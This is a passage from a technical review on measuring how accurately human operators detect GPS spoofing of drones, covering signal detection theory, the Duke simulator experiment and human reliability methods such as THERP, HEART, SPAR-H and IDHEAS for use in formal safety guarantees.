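The operator's accuracy matters if a "match" answer can reset the timer. A missed attack then gives the drone another ten minutes from a false starting point, and the probability of harm again depends on the hit rate. If the operator's answers can only end a flight early, the safety guarantee holds for any operator, including one who guesses. False alarms then waste flights but can't cause harm, as long as landing early is safe. This arrangement suits short missions. On a longer mission, the drone's position has to be confirmed again along the way, and if only the operator can confirm it, the guarantee has to include how often the operator is right.

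Operators also make decisions that the automatic checks can't. They have to choose where the geofence goes, and a monitor can enforce the fence perfectly even if it is badly placed. They also have to judge whether a search is worth the risk and deal with situations that the designers left out.

Bainbridge's warning about leftover tasks applies to all of this work. If software handles the easy cases, the operator is left with the harder ones and gets less practice, so the most successful automation may need the most investment in training. Giving operators more signals to respond to is a common suggestion for keeping them alert, but Bainbridge cautions against doing this by making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. This is a reason for drone operators to practise on simulated attacks in a training system rather than on staged navigation failures during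 real missions.

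## How the accuracy of an operator's decisions is measured

Some guarantees depend on how often the operator catches an attack. The usual way to measure that rate is to give people a mixture of real attacks and harmless cases and count their right answers. But the percentage of right answers can be a poor guide to who is better at the task.

Suppose two operators each check 100 drones under attack and 100 that are not. The first gets 84 of each group right. The second catches 98 of the attacks but also reports attacks on 50 of the harmless drones, for 74 percent right overall. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, applies the same percentages to a memory test and shows that both people may be equally good at telling the two kinds of case apart, with the second just more willing to say yes. For a drone near a hazard zone, the operator with the lower score may be the better choice, because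 they miss 2 attacks in 100 instead of 16.

### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for decisions based on uncertain evidence, starts from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$H=\frac{\text{attacks reported as attacks}}{\text{all attacks}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{harmless cases reported as attacks}}{\text{all harmless cases}}.$$

The theory assumes that an operator who compares the camera picture with the map forms an impression of how badly the two disagree. Impressions vary, so the operator sometimes mistakes a true position for a false one or the reverse, but the disagreement seems greater on average during an attack. The operator reports an attack when the impression passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both $H$ and $F$. To raise $H$ alone, the operator has to get better at telling true positions from false ones, or needs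 a clearer picture.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impression from an attack and the average from a harmless case, in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from the two rates:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}.$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Both operators in the example have a $d'$ of about 2. The first has a $c$ of 0, and the second has a $c$ of about −1, a strong leaning towards "attack". A positive $c$ means reluctance to report one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that some authors omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. (Wixted's printed formula omits it, although the article's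 text gives the second person a $c$ of −1.)

$d'$ measures skill alone only if the operator's impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread for attacks and harmless cases. Otherwise, $d'$ also changes with the operator's threshold. Yes-or-no answers alone aren't enough to check whether this condition holds.

### The Duke experiment

The 36-person experiment behind Elfar and colleagues' model is the main source of such figures for geolocation tasks. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, conclude from it that people and automation can work together to detect spoofing. The participants, aged 19 to 34, had no formal training. They read a tutorial and practised for 18 minutes, then did two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Half the work was unrelated to attacks. Participants also steered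 drones around hazards that appeared and disappeared, and counted road intersections in the camera picture when a drone reached a target.

Occasionally, the simulator turned a drone 30 to 60 degrees off its heading, and 10 to 20 seconds later the participant received an alert that the drone might be under attack. Other alerts were false. After a geolocation task, the participant either sent the drone home or dismissed the alert. Each participant received nine alerts in the six-drone session and six in the other session. Seven of the 15 were false.

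The researchers published percentages, from which the approximate counts follow.

| Alert | Operator says "attack" | Operator says "false alert" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | 225 (78%) | 63 (22%) | 288 |
| false | 40 (16%) | 212 (84%) | 252 |

So $H$ is 0.78 and $F$ is 0.16, which gives

$$d'=0.77-(-0.99)\approx1.77,\qquad c=-\frac{0.77-0.99}{2}\approx0.11.$$

As a group, the participants were slightly reluctant to report an attack. Under the theory's assumptions, a $d'$ of 1.77 means that someone shown a real attack and a false alert side by side would pick out the attack about 89 percent of the time.

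The researchers call missed attacks (22 percent) "false positives" and false alarms (16 percent) "false negatives", the reverse of normal usage. Swapping the two rates in a model because of these labels would change the small mission's hazard probability from 0.022 to 0.016.

In 47 of the 72 sessions (65 percent), the participant got at least 80 percent of the alerts right. The sessions were so short that this meant making at most one mistake. Twelve participants lost at least one drone to an attack. The published figure is 17 percent of participants, but 12 is a third of the 36 participants and 17 percent of the 72 sessions.

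Doubling the number of drones had no significant effect on detection, although the average damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4. A modest effect is still possible, because with this many alerts the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points, even if every answer were independent.

Participants who spent longer on the alerts tended to get fewer of them right (correlation −0.375). The researchers take this as a reason to guide operators towards earlier decisions. But a confusing view could cause both slowness and mistakes, in which case hurrying operators wouldn't help. Participants who spent longer counting intersections also tended to do worse on the alerts (−0.275), which may simply be because their attention was on the counting.

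Participants with more video-game experience were more accurate. Half of all participants had little or no experience, and seven of the 12 who lost drones had none. The two who played every day got all their alerts right, but they answered only 30 between them, and people with a true error rate of nearly 10 percent would get 30 in a row right one time in twenty.

### What people looked at

Elfar and colleagues report an error rate of 15.0 percent when participants compared road patterns, 19.3 percent for landmarks and 20.4 percent for changes in terrain. (Another published figure for roads, from the same experiment, is 13.9 percent.) The difference between roads and terrain is small enough to be due to chance. Participants also chose what to look at, so the error rate for roads may be lower because people used roads where they were distinctive.

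These rates cover 641 "geolocation attempts", although 36 participants with 15 alerts each gives only 540 alerts. The most likely explanation is that some participants compared more than one feature before answering an alert, and each comparison counted as an attempt. The error rate per attempt, averaged over the three kinds of feature, is about 17 percent, compared with 19 percent per alert. The rate per alert is the right one for a mission model in which each check produces one answer.

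Zhu and colleagues also used a hidden Markov model to look for strategies in the participants' behaviour. They found two dominant strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to a correct detection. These data therefore give little reason to expect that teaching everyone one of the two strategies would raise the hit rate.

### The same skill with a different threshold

The measured rates come from people who weighed mistakes in one particular way. If their $d'$ stayed at 1.77 and only their threshold changed, the theory predicts other pairs of rates. The last two columns show the results of using each pair in the small mission, where one position report in ten is false.

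| Threshold for reporting an attack | $H$ | $F$ | Drone enters hazard zone | Drone reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 55% | 5% | 0.045 | 0.86 |
| as measured | 78% | 16% | 0.022 | 0.76 |
| low | 90% | 31% | 0.010 | 0.62 |
| very low | 99% | 71% | 0.001 | 0.26 |

An operator with the same eyesight and the same map could therefore support a hazard bound of 0.045 or 0.001, depending on the threshold. Instructions and rewards can move the threshold, so experimenters have to measure the rates under the instructions and rewards that will apply on the mission. If a modeller fixed $d'$ but left the threshold open, the worst possible operator would set it so high that they never reported an attack, and the hazard probability would return to 0.1, its value without any check.

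Radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays, partly because they had different response biases, according to Stanislaw and Todorov. The remedy was to have them go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. A drone operator could work the same way, although the benefit depends on the second look not repeating the mistakes of the first.

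### How far to believe a report of an attack

Someone who hears the operator say "attack" wants to know how likely it is that there is one. That depends on $r$, the share of alerts that are real, as well as on the operator:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{operator says "attack"})=\frac{rH}{rH+(1-r)F}.$$

In the Duke experiment, just over half the alerts were for real attacks, and operators who reported an attack were right about 85 percent of the time. With the same $H$ and $F$ but fewer real attacks, their reports of an attack would be right much less often.

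| Share of alerts that are real | "Attack" is right | "False alert" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 85% | 23% |
| 10% | 35% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

In the last row, 10,000 alerts include 100 real attacks. The operator catches 78 of them and reports 1,584 of the 9,900 false alerts as attacks. About 20 drones therefore go home needlessly for each one that the operator saves, even though $H$ and $F$ have not changed. Whether they stay the same for real operators when attacks are rare is a separate question. A study should publish $H$ and $F$ because a modeller can combine them with any $r$. A figure such as "85 percent of reported attacks were real" applies only to the mixture of real and false alerts in the test.

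The mix of real and false finds that an operator judges depends partly on how the system is set up. In Barr and colleagues' study, the operator sets two confidence thresholds for the search drones. When a drone's confidence in a find passes the higher threshold, the drone waits for the operator to approve or reject it. If the confidence passes only the lower one, the operator gets an alert that expires after a while, and the drone scans the object again and drops it if the confidence doesn't rise. Lowering either threshold sends the operator more real victims and more false ones. An error rate measured at one setting therefore reflects the mix at that setting, and researchers have to decide whether an alert that expired unseen counts as a miss.

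Newer systems can also give operators a lot to check. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a language model plans routes for up to five drones from a single sentence, and the operator's remaining job is verification. The system finds the incident in most missions but can still give the operator dozens of frames to inspect. Nobody has measured how well operators do this. The tests involved no human participants, and the paper describes its statements about operators as hypotheses.

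### From counts to a bound

The 78 percent comes from only 288 answers to real attacks. If those answers were independent, the standard exact method would give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 73 to 83 percent.

But the answers came from only 36 people, eight each. If some people are much better than others, eight answers from one person are weaker evidence about operators in general than one answer from each of eight people. The session results suggest that participants differed. Of the 72 sessions, 23 were free of mistakes, compared with about 15 expected if everyone had had the same chances of a right answer.

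Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people. A simple model of varying ability reproduces the 23 perfect sessions with a $\rho$ of about 0.1. With $m$ answers per person, the effective number of answers falls by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+7\times0.1=1.7.$$

The 288 attacks then carry about as much information as 169 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 71 to 84 percent. Even this interval may be too narrow, because a cautious person misses more attacks but gets more false alerts right, and these differences partly cancel out in a count of perfect sessions.

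Pooling also distorts $d'$. If two operators each have a $d'$ of 2, but one has a $c$ of 1 and the other a $c$ of −1, their combined hit rate is 74 percent and their false-alarm rate is 26 percent, which gives a $d'$ of 1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and bias. The Duke $d'$ of 1.77 comes from pooled rates, so the typical participant's may have been higher.

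$d'$ is hard to calculate for each person separately because a perfect score has no finite $z$. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to each total. With eight real alerts and seven false ones, a participant who made no mistakes would get a $d'$ of 3.13, whatever their ability. One person's hit rate is just as uncertain, since someone who catches all eight attacks has a 95 percent interval that starts at 63 percent.

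Low error rates need far more data. If an operator's error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent answers without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is below 0.001, this chance has to be at most 0.05 when $p$ is 0.001:

$$n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

Showing that operators make fewer than 1 error in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a single error. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700. At eight real attacks per participant, 3,000 attacks would take 375 participants, and more once the clustering is taken into account. The operators would also need a true error rate well below that limit to be likely to pass. With a true rate of 1 in 1,000 they would pass one time in twenty, and with 1 in 10,000 about three times in four.

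### Carrying the interval into a guarantee

The modeller can enter the measured $H$ and $F$ into an interval model as ranges. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* explains that, for the whole guarantee to hold with confidence $1-\delta$, the modeller divides $\delta$ among all the probabilities estimated from data. The small mission has two such probabilities, so for 95 percent confidence overall, each interval needs 97.5 percent.

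After correction for clustering, the Duke data give an $H$ of at least 0.70 and an $F$ of at most 0.24. The probability of entering the hazard zone is therefore at most $0.1\times0.30=0.03$, and the probability of reaching the target is at least $0.9\times0.76\approx0.68$. The measured rates alone would give 0.022 and 0.76. The 0.03 is a limit on a probability in the mission, and the 95 percent is the confidence level of the experimental bounds used to calculate it.

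Dividing the confidence among many error rates makes each interval wider. With separate error rates for 100 situations, each interval would need 99.95 percent confidence, making it almost twice as wide as a 95 percent interval from the same number of cases. Each situation would also have only a fraction of the cases, which would widen its interval further. Using one rate for all situations gives a tighter bound but assumes that they are equally difficult.

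If an operator makes no errors in testing, the interval for their error rate starts at zero, so the model leaves open whether they can make an error. This causes no trouble when computing the probability of reaching a target or a hazard zone, but *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that it matters for the full range of temporal-logic properties, including those about behaviour that never ends. For example, if attacks keep coming during an endless patrol, an operator with any fixed error rate above zero will eventually miss one, while an operator with a rate of exactly zero never will. Verifying the full range of properties is more like solving a game and needs a special kind of automaton. For a person, the modeller can reasonably rule out zero and start the interval at a tiny positive number.

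### Knowing the right answer

All these calculations require knowing which alerts were real. This is easy in the Duke simulator, because the software stages the attacks. According to Duke University's project page, experimenters can choose the attacks' timing and target regions, and whether they are aggressive or stealthy.

Records from real missions can overstate an operator's accuracy because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose a log lists 40 attacks caught and five missed, a hit rate of 89 percent. If there were another 15 attacks that nobody noticed, the true hit rate is 67 percent.

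A simulator avoids this problem, but its results apply only to the attacks simulated. The Duke researchers chose turns of 30 to 60 degrees because people can notice a difference in direction of about 2 degrees. An attacker who pushes a drone sideways at 0.1 metres per second while it flies at 15 metres per second changes its direction by only 0.4 degrees. The operator would not see that change and would have to notice instead that the drone is in the wrong place. An alert had also told participants in the experiment which drone to check. A slow attack may trigger no alert, and this is the kind of attack against which a human check would be most valuable. The 78 percent hit rate therefore applies to large deviations that something else has already flagged.

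Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots without giving them any alerts. Each pilot flew three simulated flights in a light aircraft, all with false navigation data. Because no flights had normal data, the study can't provide a false-alarm rate, and a pilot who blamed satellite navigation every time would have appeared perfectly accurate. Wixted describes testing only one kind of case as a surprisingly common mistake in studies that report accuracy, though Durieux and colleagues mainly wanted to observe how pilots behave.

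The researchers acknowledge that the simulator had limits. They couldn't falsify the aircraft's position on one of the cockpit displays, so attentive pilots could find the right answer there, which probably reduced the number of errors. Some pilots also did things that would have been dangerous in a real aircraft, which suggests that they didn't treat the risk as real.

Professional operators' decisions need to be tested too. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports on tabletop simulations in which software detected cyber attacks and suggested responses to active military drone pilots, such as switching from satellite to inertial navigation. The pilots found the detection useful, but some of their reactions were not what the experiment's designers had expected.

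### Answers that come too late

A right answer is useful only if the operator gives it in time. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and 30 degrees off course drifts sideways at 7.5 metres per second, and crosses a 300-metre safety margin in 40 seconds. If the alert takes 10 to 20 seconds to appear, as in the Duke experiment, the operator has 20 to 30 seconds left. The model must therefore include the probability that the operator answers correctly within that time.

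The student pilots took 47 seconds on average to respond. Beginners averaged 52 seconds, the intermediate group 47 and the most advanced 42. Durieux and colleagues report that experience had a highly significant effect on these times, but their test doesn't support this. Its statistic, 221.90, is exactly the result of comparing the three average times with the numbers of the three levels (1, 2 and 3), which doesn't test whether experience affects response time. The trend may be real, but the averages alone aren't enough to show that.

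Quick responses were also not always correct. All the pilots seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. A model that used response times as detection times would count attacks as detected even when the pilots hadn't recognised them.

### Studies that measure something else

Many recent studies of drone operators measure things that can't go directly into a mission model. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), on pilots who each supervise many delivery drones, defines performance as workload, situation awareness and focus of attention. *FleetScape* (2026) freezes a simulation and asks experienced drone pilots how many drones have stopped because of problems such as GPS loss, and how many are likely to stop in the next minute. A pilot could answer all these questions correctly and still misjudge whether a particular drone's position is false. Such measures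 can help explain why a hit rate changes, but they don't give the hit rate itself.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) scores operators' decisions. People watch seven-second clips of a swarm in which one drone disappears, then report which of four colours it was. Because a drone disappears in every clip, people don't have to decide whether anything happened, and their scores don't depend on how readily they would report a problem. This is a good way to compare swarm sizes, but it is less useful for a guarantee, because an operator on a mission has to decide whether something is wrong. Someone who noticed nothing would also be right about a quarter of the time by guessing.

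A single accuracy score is even harder to interpret when software advises the operator. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Someone who always followed the advice would score 75 percent without making any judgement. For a model, the useful rates are how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. Showing participants more about how the software reached its advice improved their accuracy, but showing them its confidence level did not.

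### Asking how sure the operator is

An experimenter can get more information from each answer by asking for a rating, from "definitely an attack" to "definitely not". Six possible ratings give five pairs of $H$ and $F$, one for each place where the experimenter could set the threshold between yes and no. The experimenter can then measure what happens at different thresholds, instead of extrapolating from one pair as in the table above, and can test whether the two spreads are equal. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* shows that detailed scoring is practical in aviation research. It scored simulated decisions about flight paths near hazardous weather by the proportion correct, $d'$ and $c$, and recorded the person's confidence on every trial.

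During a mission, the software could also use confidence ratings, accepting "definitely a match" and treating "probably a match" as a request for another look. This works only if operators are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, average confidence was lower for hard decisions (5.03) than for easy ones (6.25). But it also rose with the reliability of the assistance system, from 5.90 to 6.61 for easy decisions and from 4.88 to 5.16 for hard ones.

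In the mine-detection task of *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people had lower sensitivity and confidence with an aid that raised many false alarms than when they worked alone, so a drop in confidence would have been a useful warning of poorer detection. Telling them how many false alarms to expect didn't significantly improve their detection. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that fatigue separately affects people's performance and how they judge it. A rule that accepts only confident answers therefore needs testing with both rested and tired operators.

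## Error probabilities from human reliability analysis

A designer often needs an error rate for a decision nobody has tested, perhaps because the control screen exists only as drawings or the situation is too rare to stage often. Human reliability analysis, which was developed mainly for nuclear power plants, can estimate that rate. An analyst takes a base error probability for similar tasks and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure.

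The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain began developing in the 1960s and published in its final form in 1983. The analyst splits a job into small steps, such as reading a dial or turning a switch, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for stress and skill. An event tree then combines the steps with any chances to catch a mistake. If a job has four steps, each with an error probability of 0.003, and nobody can correct a slip, the probability of at least one error is $1-0.997^4$, or about 1.2 percent. (THERP also has rules for errors that make later errors more likely.)

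This works best for following a procedure. For diagnosis (working out what has gone wrong), THERP bases the failure probability largely on the time available. Its standard curve for control rooms gives a probability of 1 after one minute, 0.1 after ten and 0.001 after thirty. By that curve, a drone operator with 30 seconds to judge a spoofing alert is certain to fail. Yet participants in the Duke experiment, who had at most a few minutes for each alert, caught 78 percent of the attacks. The curve describes a crew diagnosing a fault in a plant with many alarms, and there is little reason to expect it to fit someone comparing a picture with a map.

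### HEART: a base rate and a list of bad conditions

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, treats a task as a whole. The analyst chooses one of nine general task types, which supplies a base rate $r$, and then picks the relevant conditions from a list of 38. Each condition has a maximum multiplier $E_j$. The analyst judges what proportion $A_j$ of the full effect is present, from 0 to 1, and computes

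$$p=r\prod_j\big[(E_j-1)A_j+1\big].$$

A condition that is absent contributes a factor of 1, and one that is fully present contributes $E_j$. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give these multipliers among others:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| unfamiliar task | 17 |
| shortage of time | 11 |
| distraction or interruption | 4 |
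| worst time of day (about 3 a.m.) compared with the best (about 4 p.m.) | 2.4 |
| high emotional stress | 2 |
| boredom | 1.4 |
| each 24 hours without sleep | 1.2 |

Suppose an operator has to judge a spoofing alert while supervising several other drones. The analyst classes this as a routine, practised, rapid task, for which HEART's base error rate is 0.02. If the shortage of time is 20 percent of the worst case, it multiplies that rate by $10\times0.2+1=3$. Distraction at 50 percent of the worst case multiplies it by a further $3\times0.5+1=2.5$. The error probability is then $0.02\times3\times2.5=0.15$, not far from the 19 percent of alerts that the Duke participants got wrong.

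That agreement is very weak evidence for the method. Another analyst might class the same check as a fairly simple task done quickly or with scant attention, with a base rate of 0.09, and get an error probability of 0.68. A third might class it as a complex task that needs a high level of skill, with a base rate of 0.16, and get 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. Someone who already knows the measured rate can always choose ratings that reproduce it, so only predictions made before the rate is known can test the method.

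The multipliers rest on uneven evidence. Williams, who devised HEART, and Bell went through some 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 with usable error data. They concluded that 32 of the 38 original conditions were fit for purpose, but the 32 include some for which they found no new evidence either way. Their multiplier for unnecessary extra people on a task comes from two old studies and a newer one in which learner drivers failed their test more often with another candidate present. Bell and Williams are more confident about which conditions matter most than about the size of each effect.

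Engineers have adapted HEART to particular industries by replacing its general task types with more specific ones. Versions exist for railways and for air traffic controllers (CARA). A version for drone operators would need a task type for geolocation checks, and the Duke data could supply a first base rate for it. Analysts would then use HEART only to adjust that experimental rate for conditions the experiment left out.

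### SPAR-H and a possible spoofing attack

US nuclear regulators use a simpler method called SPAR-H. It starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button, then applies multipliers for eight conditions, including time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the displays. Boring and Blackman traced most of these multipliers to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is not independent support for either.

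For a spoofing alert, almost all the difficulty is in the diagnosis. Suppose the analyst rates the time as barely adequate (a multiplier of 10), the complexity as high (5) and the stress as high (2), and everything else as normal. Plain multiplication gives

$$0.01\times10\times5\times2=1.0,$$

so the operator always fails. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases. If $N$ is the base probability and $M$ is the product of the multipliers, then

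$$p=\frac{N M}{N(M-1)+1}=\frac{0.01\times100}{0.01\times99+1}\approx0.50.$$

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the resulting probability can never exceed 1. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those by 100 gives 100 to 99, or a probability of about 0.5.

Analysts may disagree about when to use the correction. The 2005 manual calls for it whenever three or more conditions are adverse, which gives 0.50 here. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) applies it when the probability would otherwise exceed 1. The plain product is exactly 1.0, so on a literal reading the correction does not apply and the operator is certain to fail. If stress then rose from high to extreme, which has a multiplier of 5, the product would exceed 1, the correction would apply, and the error probability would fall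 to 0.72.

The choice of which conditions to count makes a bigger difference. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice. If the check is hard only because time is short, the analyst should rate time as adverse and leave complexity at normal. Stress is often a side effect of time pressure and complexity.

| Conditions counted as adverse | Plain multiplication | With the correction |
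|---|---|---|
| time | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| time and complexity | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| time, complexity and stress | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The Duke participants' miss rate of 0.22 lies between the first two rows. All three rows describe the same operator and the same alert.

The steps in the time rating also suit a control room better than a drone mission. If an operator needs 25 seconds to compare the picture with the map and has 30, the time is rated normal and the base rate of 0.01 stands. With exactly 25 seconds, the time is barely adequate and the probability rises to 0.1. With 20 seconds, it is inadequate and the method treats failure as certain. Whaley and colleagues caution analysts against relying on time estimates so precise that they trigger these jumps. The operator also gets little credit for spare time, because the rating for extra diagnosis time requires more than 30 minutes.

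SPAR-H also produces one error probability, but a yes-or-no check needs two, one for missed attacks and one for false alarms. Nuclear analysts usually estimate the chance that a crew will fail to do something in time, which corresponds to missing an attack and doesn't cover false alarms. If a modeller used 0.50 for both errors, the operator would be guessing and the check would provide no information. With 1.0 for both, the operator would always be wrong, and the software could get the right answer by reversing the operator's.

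Whaley and colleagues suggest never assigning a probability below 0.00001 to a single error. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours, so a smaller error probability would be comparable to the chance that the operator dies. Whaley and colleagues expect typical values for responses to an emergency to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001.

### IDHEAS and the rule for combining conditions

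The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method, IDHEAS, starts from the mental work that a task requires, such as detecting a signal, understanding it and deciding what to do. Its version for assessing events, IDHEAS-ECA, computes

$$p=1-(1-P_c)(1-P_t),$$

where $P_c$ is the probability that the person's thinking or action goes wrong even with enough time, and $P_t$ is the probability that the person needs more time than there is. If operators take 20 seconds on average to check an alert, with a normal spread of 5 seconds, and the drone reaches the hazard in 30, then $P_t$ is about 0.023. With a $P_c$ of 0.15, the total is 0.17. This avoids SPAR-H's jumps, and a drone experiment could measure the response times directly.

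IDHEAS-ECA also combines most conditions by addition. It uses 1 plus the amount by which each multiplier exceeds 1, instead of the product of the multipliers. Applying that rule to the SPAR-H example gives $1+9+4+1=15$ instead of 100, and an error probability of 0.15 instead of 0.50 or 1.0. An IDHEAS analyst would not report 0.15, because IDHEAS has its own base rates and weights. Nobody has settled which rule describes people better. The Commission funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the IDHEAS-ECA rule, and the laboratory reviewed the literature and interviewed developers of other methods.

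### How well the predictions have matched real performance

Barry Kirwan and colleagues ran the best-known test of such predictions in Britain and published the results in 1997. Thirty assessors, ten each using THERP, HEART and a third method, JHEDI, estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. For 23 of the 30 assessors, the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates, so the assessors could usually tell hard tasks from easy ones, but only about 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. More than 25 years after THERP's handbook appeared, *Validating THERP* was still assessing how much work a full-scale validation of that method would take.

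Later studies compared predictions with how crews performed in simulators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, crews handled simulated accidents at the Halden research reactor project in Norway, while analysts predicted how well they would do. Different methods often gave very different probabilities for the same event. Only one team used each method, with one exception, so nobody could tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the differences.

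A follow-up in the United States separated the two. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams of analysts made predictions for a US plant. Two teams used SPAR-H, and two used each of three other approaches. The analysts visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the trainers. Four crews of five licensed operators then went through the accidents in the plant's simulator, where they had to complete certain actions in time.

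| Difficulty of the action | Crews that failed | 95 percent interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| very difficult | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| difficult | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| fairly difficult | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| easy | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |

(The intervals use the standard exact method. Liao and colleagues used a Bayesian one.)

Most teams ranked the four actions correctly, apart from some confusion over the hardest two. For most actions, teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Many teams underestimated the probability of failure for the action that all four crews failed. This is the most serious error for a guarantee, and the data are strong enough to show it. If the true failure rate had been 0.1, all four crews would fail in only one of 10,000 such studies.

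For the easy action, the predictions varied widely, and the study couldn't establish which were right because three successes are consistent with a failure rate of either 0.01 or 0.0001. Liao and colleagues think the spread shows that analysts have no agreed base rate for good conditions. A routine geolocation check by a trained operator with a clear picture would be an easy action in good conditions.

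They attribute much of the variation to choices the methods leave open, such as how finely to divide a task, how long each step takes and whether to assume that the crew will notice and correct a mistake. One outlying estimate came from a team that had misunderstood what counted as failure. Studying a scenario more thoroughly improved analysts' understanding of it, but not necessarily their estimates. Analysts who made the same choices would agree more closely, but their estimates could still be wrong.

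### From an analyst's worksheet to a model checker

Formal methods can model human error without probabilities. Bolton, Houser and Molinaro (2019), in *A formal method for assessing the impact of task-based erroneous human behavior*, start from a model of how a person should do a task and automatically add deviations, such as skipping a step or doing it at the wrong moment. The analyst sets a maximum number of errors, and the model checker tries every combination up to that limit. When applied to the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter, the method found both known and previously unknown failures. A drone designer could use it to prove that no single mistake leads to harm. The small mission would fail that test, since one wrong "match" is enough to cause harm.

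The cash-machine model, which Bolton and other colleagues published in 2021, includes error probabilities from the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM). The analyst decides whether each step involves observation, interpretation, planning or execution, and rates nine working conditions as helpful, harmful or neutral. An earlier review had found large error ranges in CREAM and inconsistencies between its three versions. A revised version therefore reduces the ratings to a single whole number, based on how many conditions help and how many harm, and a formula for each type of step converts that number into a probability. This is simpler, but it loses the differences in strength that HEART is meant to keep, where a severe shortage of time matters far more than boredom.

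One advantage of combining the two fields is that the operator's error probability can change during the mission. With a worksheet, an analyst rates the conditions once for the whole task, but a mission model already tracks how much time is left and how many alerts are waiting. The error probability can depend on these, as it does on workload and fatigue in the road-surveillance model. Bolton and colleagues can also follow a mistake through the rest of the system to see whether it causes harm, which isn't possible with a table of error rates.

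Rating the conditions still requires judgement. Wang and Pinto point out that workload has no commonly accepted formal definition, that different measures of it frequently disagree, and that performance can suffer when workload is low as well as when it is high. A multiplier that only increases with workload would not account for errors operators make because they are bored.

Machine learning may improve estimates of operator error. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, survey systems that use wearable sensors and records of how people use an interface to detect fatigue, stress or overload as they develop. They conclude that combining such software with models of human thinking markedly improves predictions, but they list scarce data, opaque algorithms and continued reliance on expert judgement as unsolved problems. A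 proof completed before take-off also cannot use an estimate made during the flight, so it would have to cover every estimate the software might produce, including wrong ones.

### How much precision survives

Suppose an analyst estimates that an operator will miss 5 percent of attacks. The table shows what the modeller can guarantee for the small mission, where one position report in ten is false, after allowing for the estimate being too low.

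| Allowance for error in the estimate | Highest miss rate | Bound on entering the hazard zone | Chance of catching three attacks in a row, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.005 | 86% |
| factor of 3 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 61% |
| factor of 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 13% |

Without a check, the hazard bound is 0.1, so the check still halves the risk after the factor-of-ten allowance. But if the original estimate of the miss rate is 0.1 or higher, as in every row of the SPAR-H example under plain multiplication, the same allowance raises the miss rate to 1 and the operator contributes nothing to the guarantee.

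Even a tenfold margin on the estimates doesn't give the confidence usually expected of a formal bound. In Kirwan's exercise, 28 percent of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten. If half of those were too low, about one bound in seven would rest on a false assumption. A model checker may print such a bound to six decimal places, but at most its order of magnitude is meaningful.

In the Duke experiment, by contrast, 36 volunteers were enough to place the miss rate between about 16 and 29 percent, a range of less than a factor of two, even after allowing for differences between people. For a check that people often get wrong, a small experiment is much more precise than any of these methods. The methods are most tempting for very rare errors, where an experiment would need thousands of trials, but that also makes their predictions hard to test.

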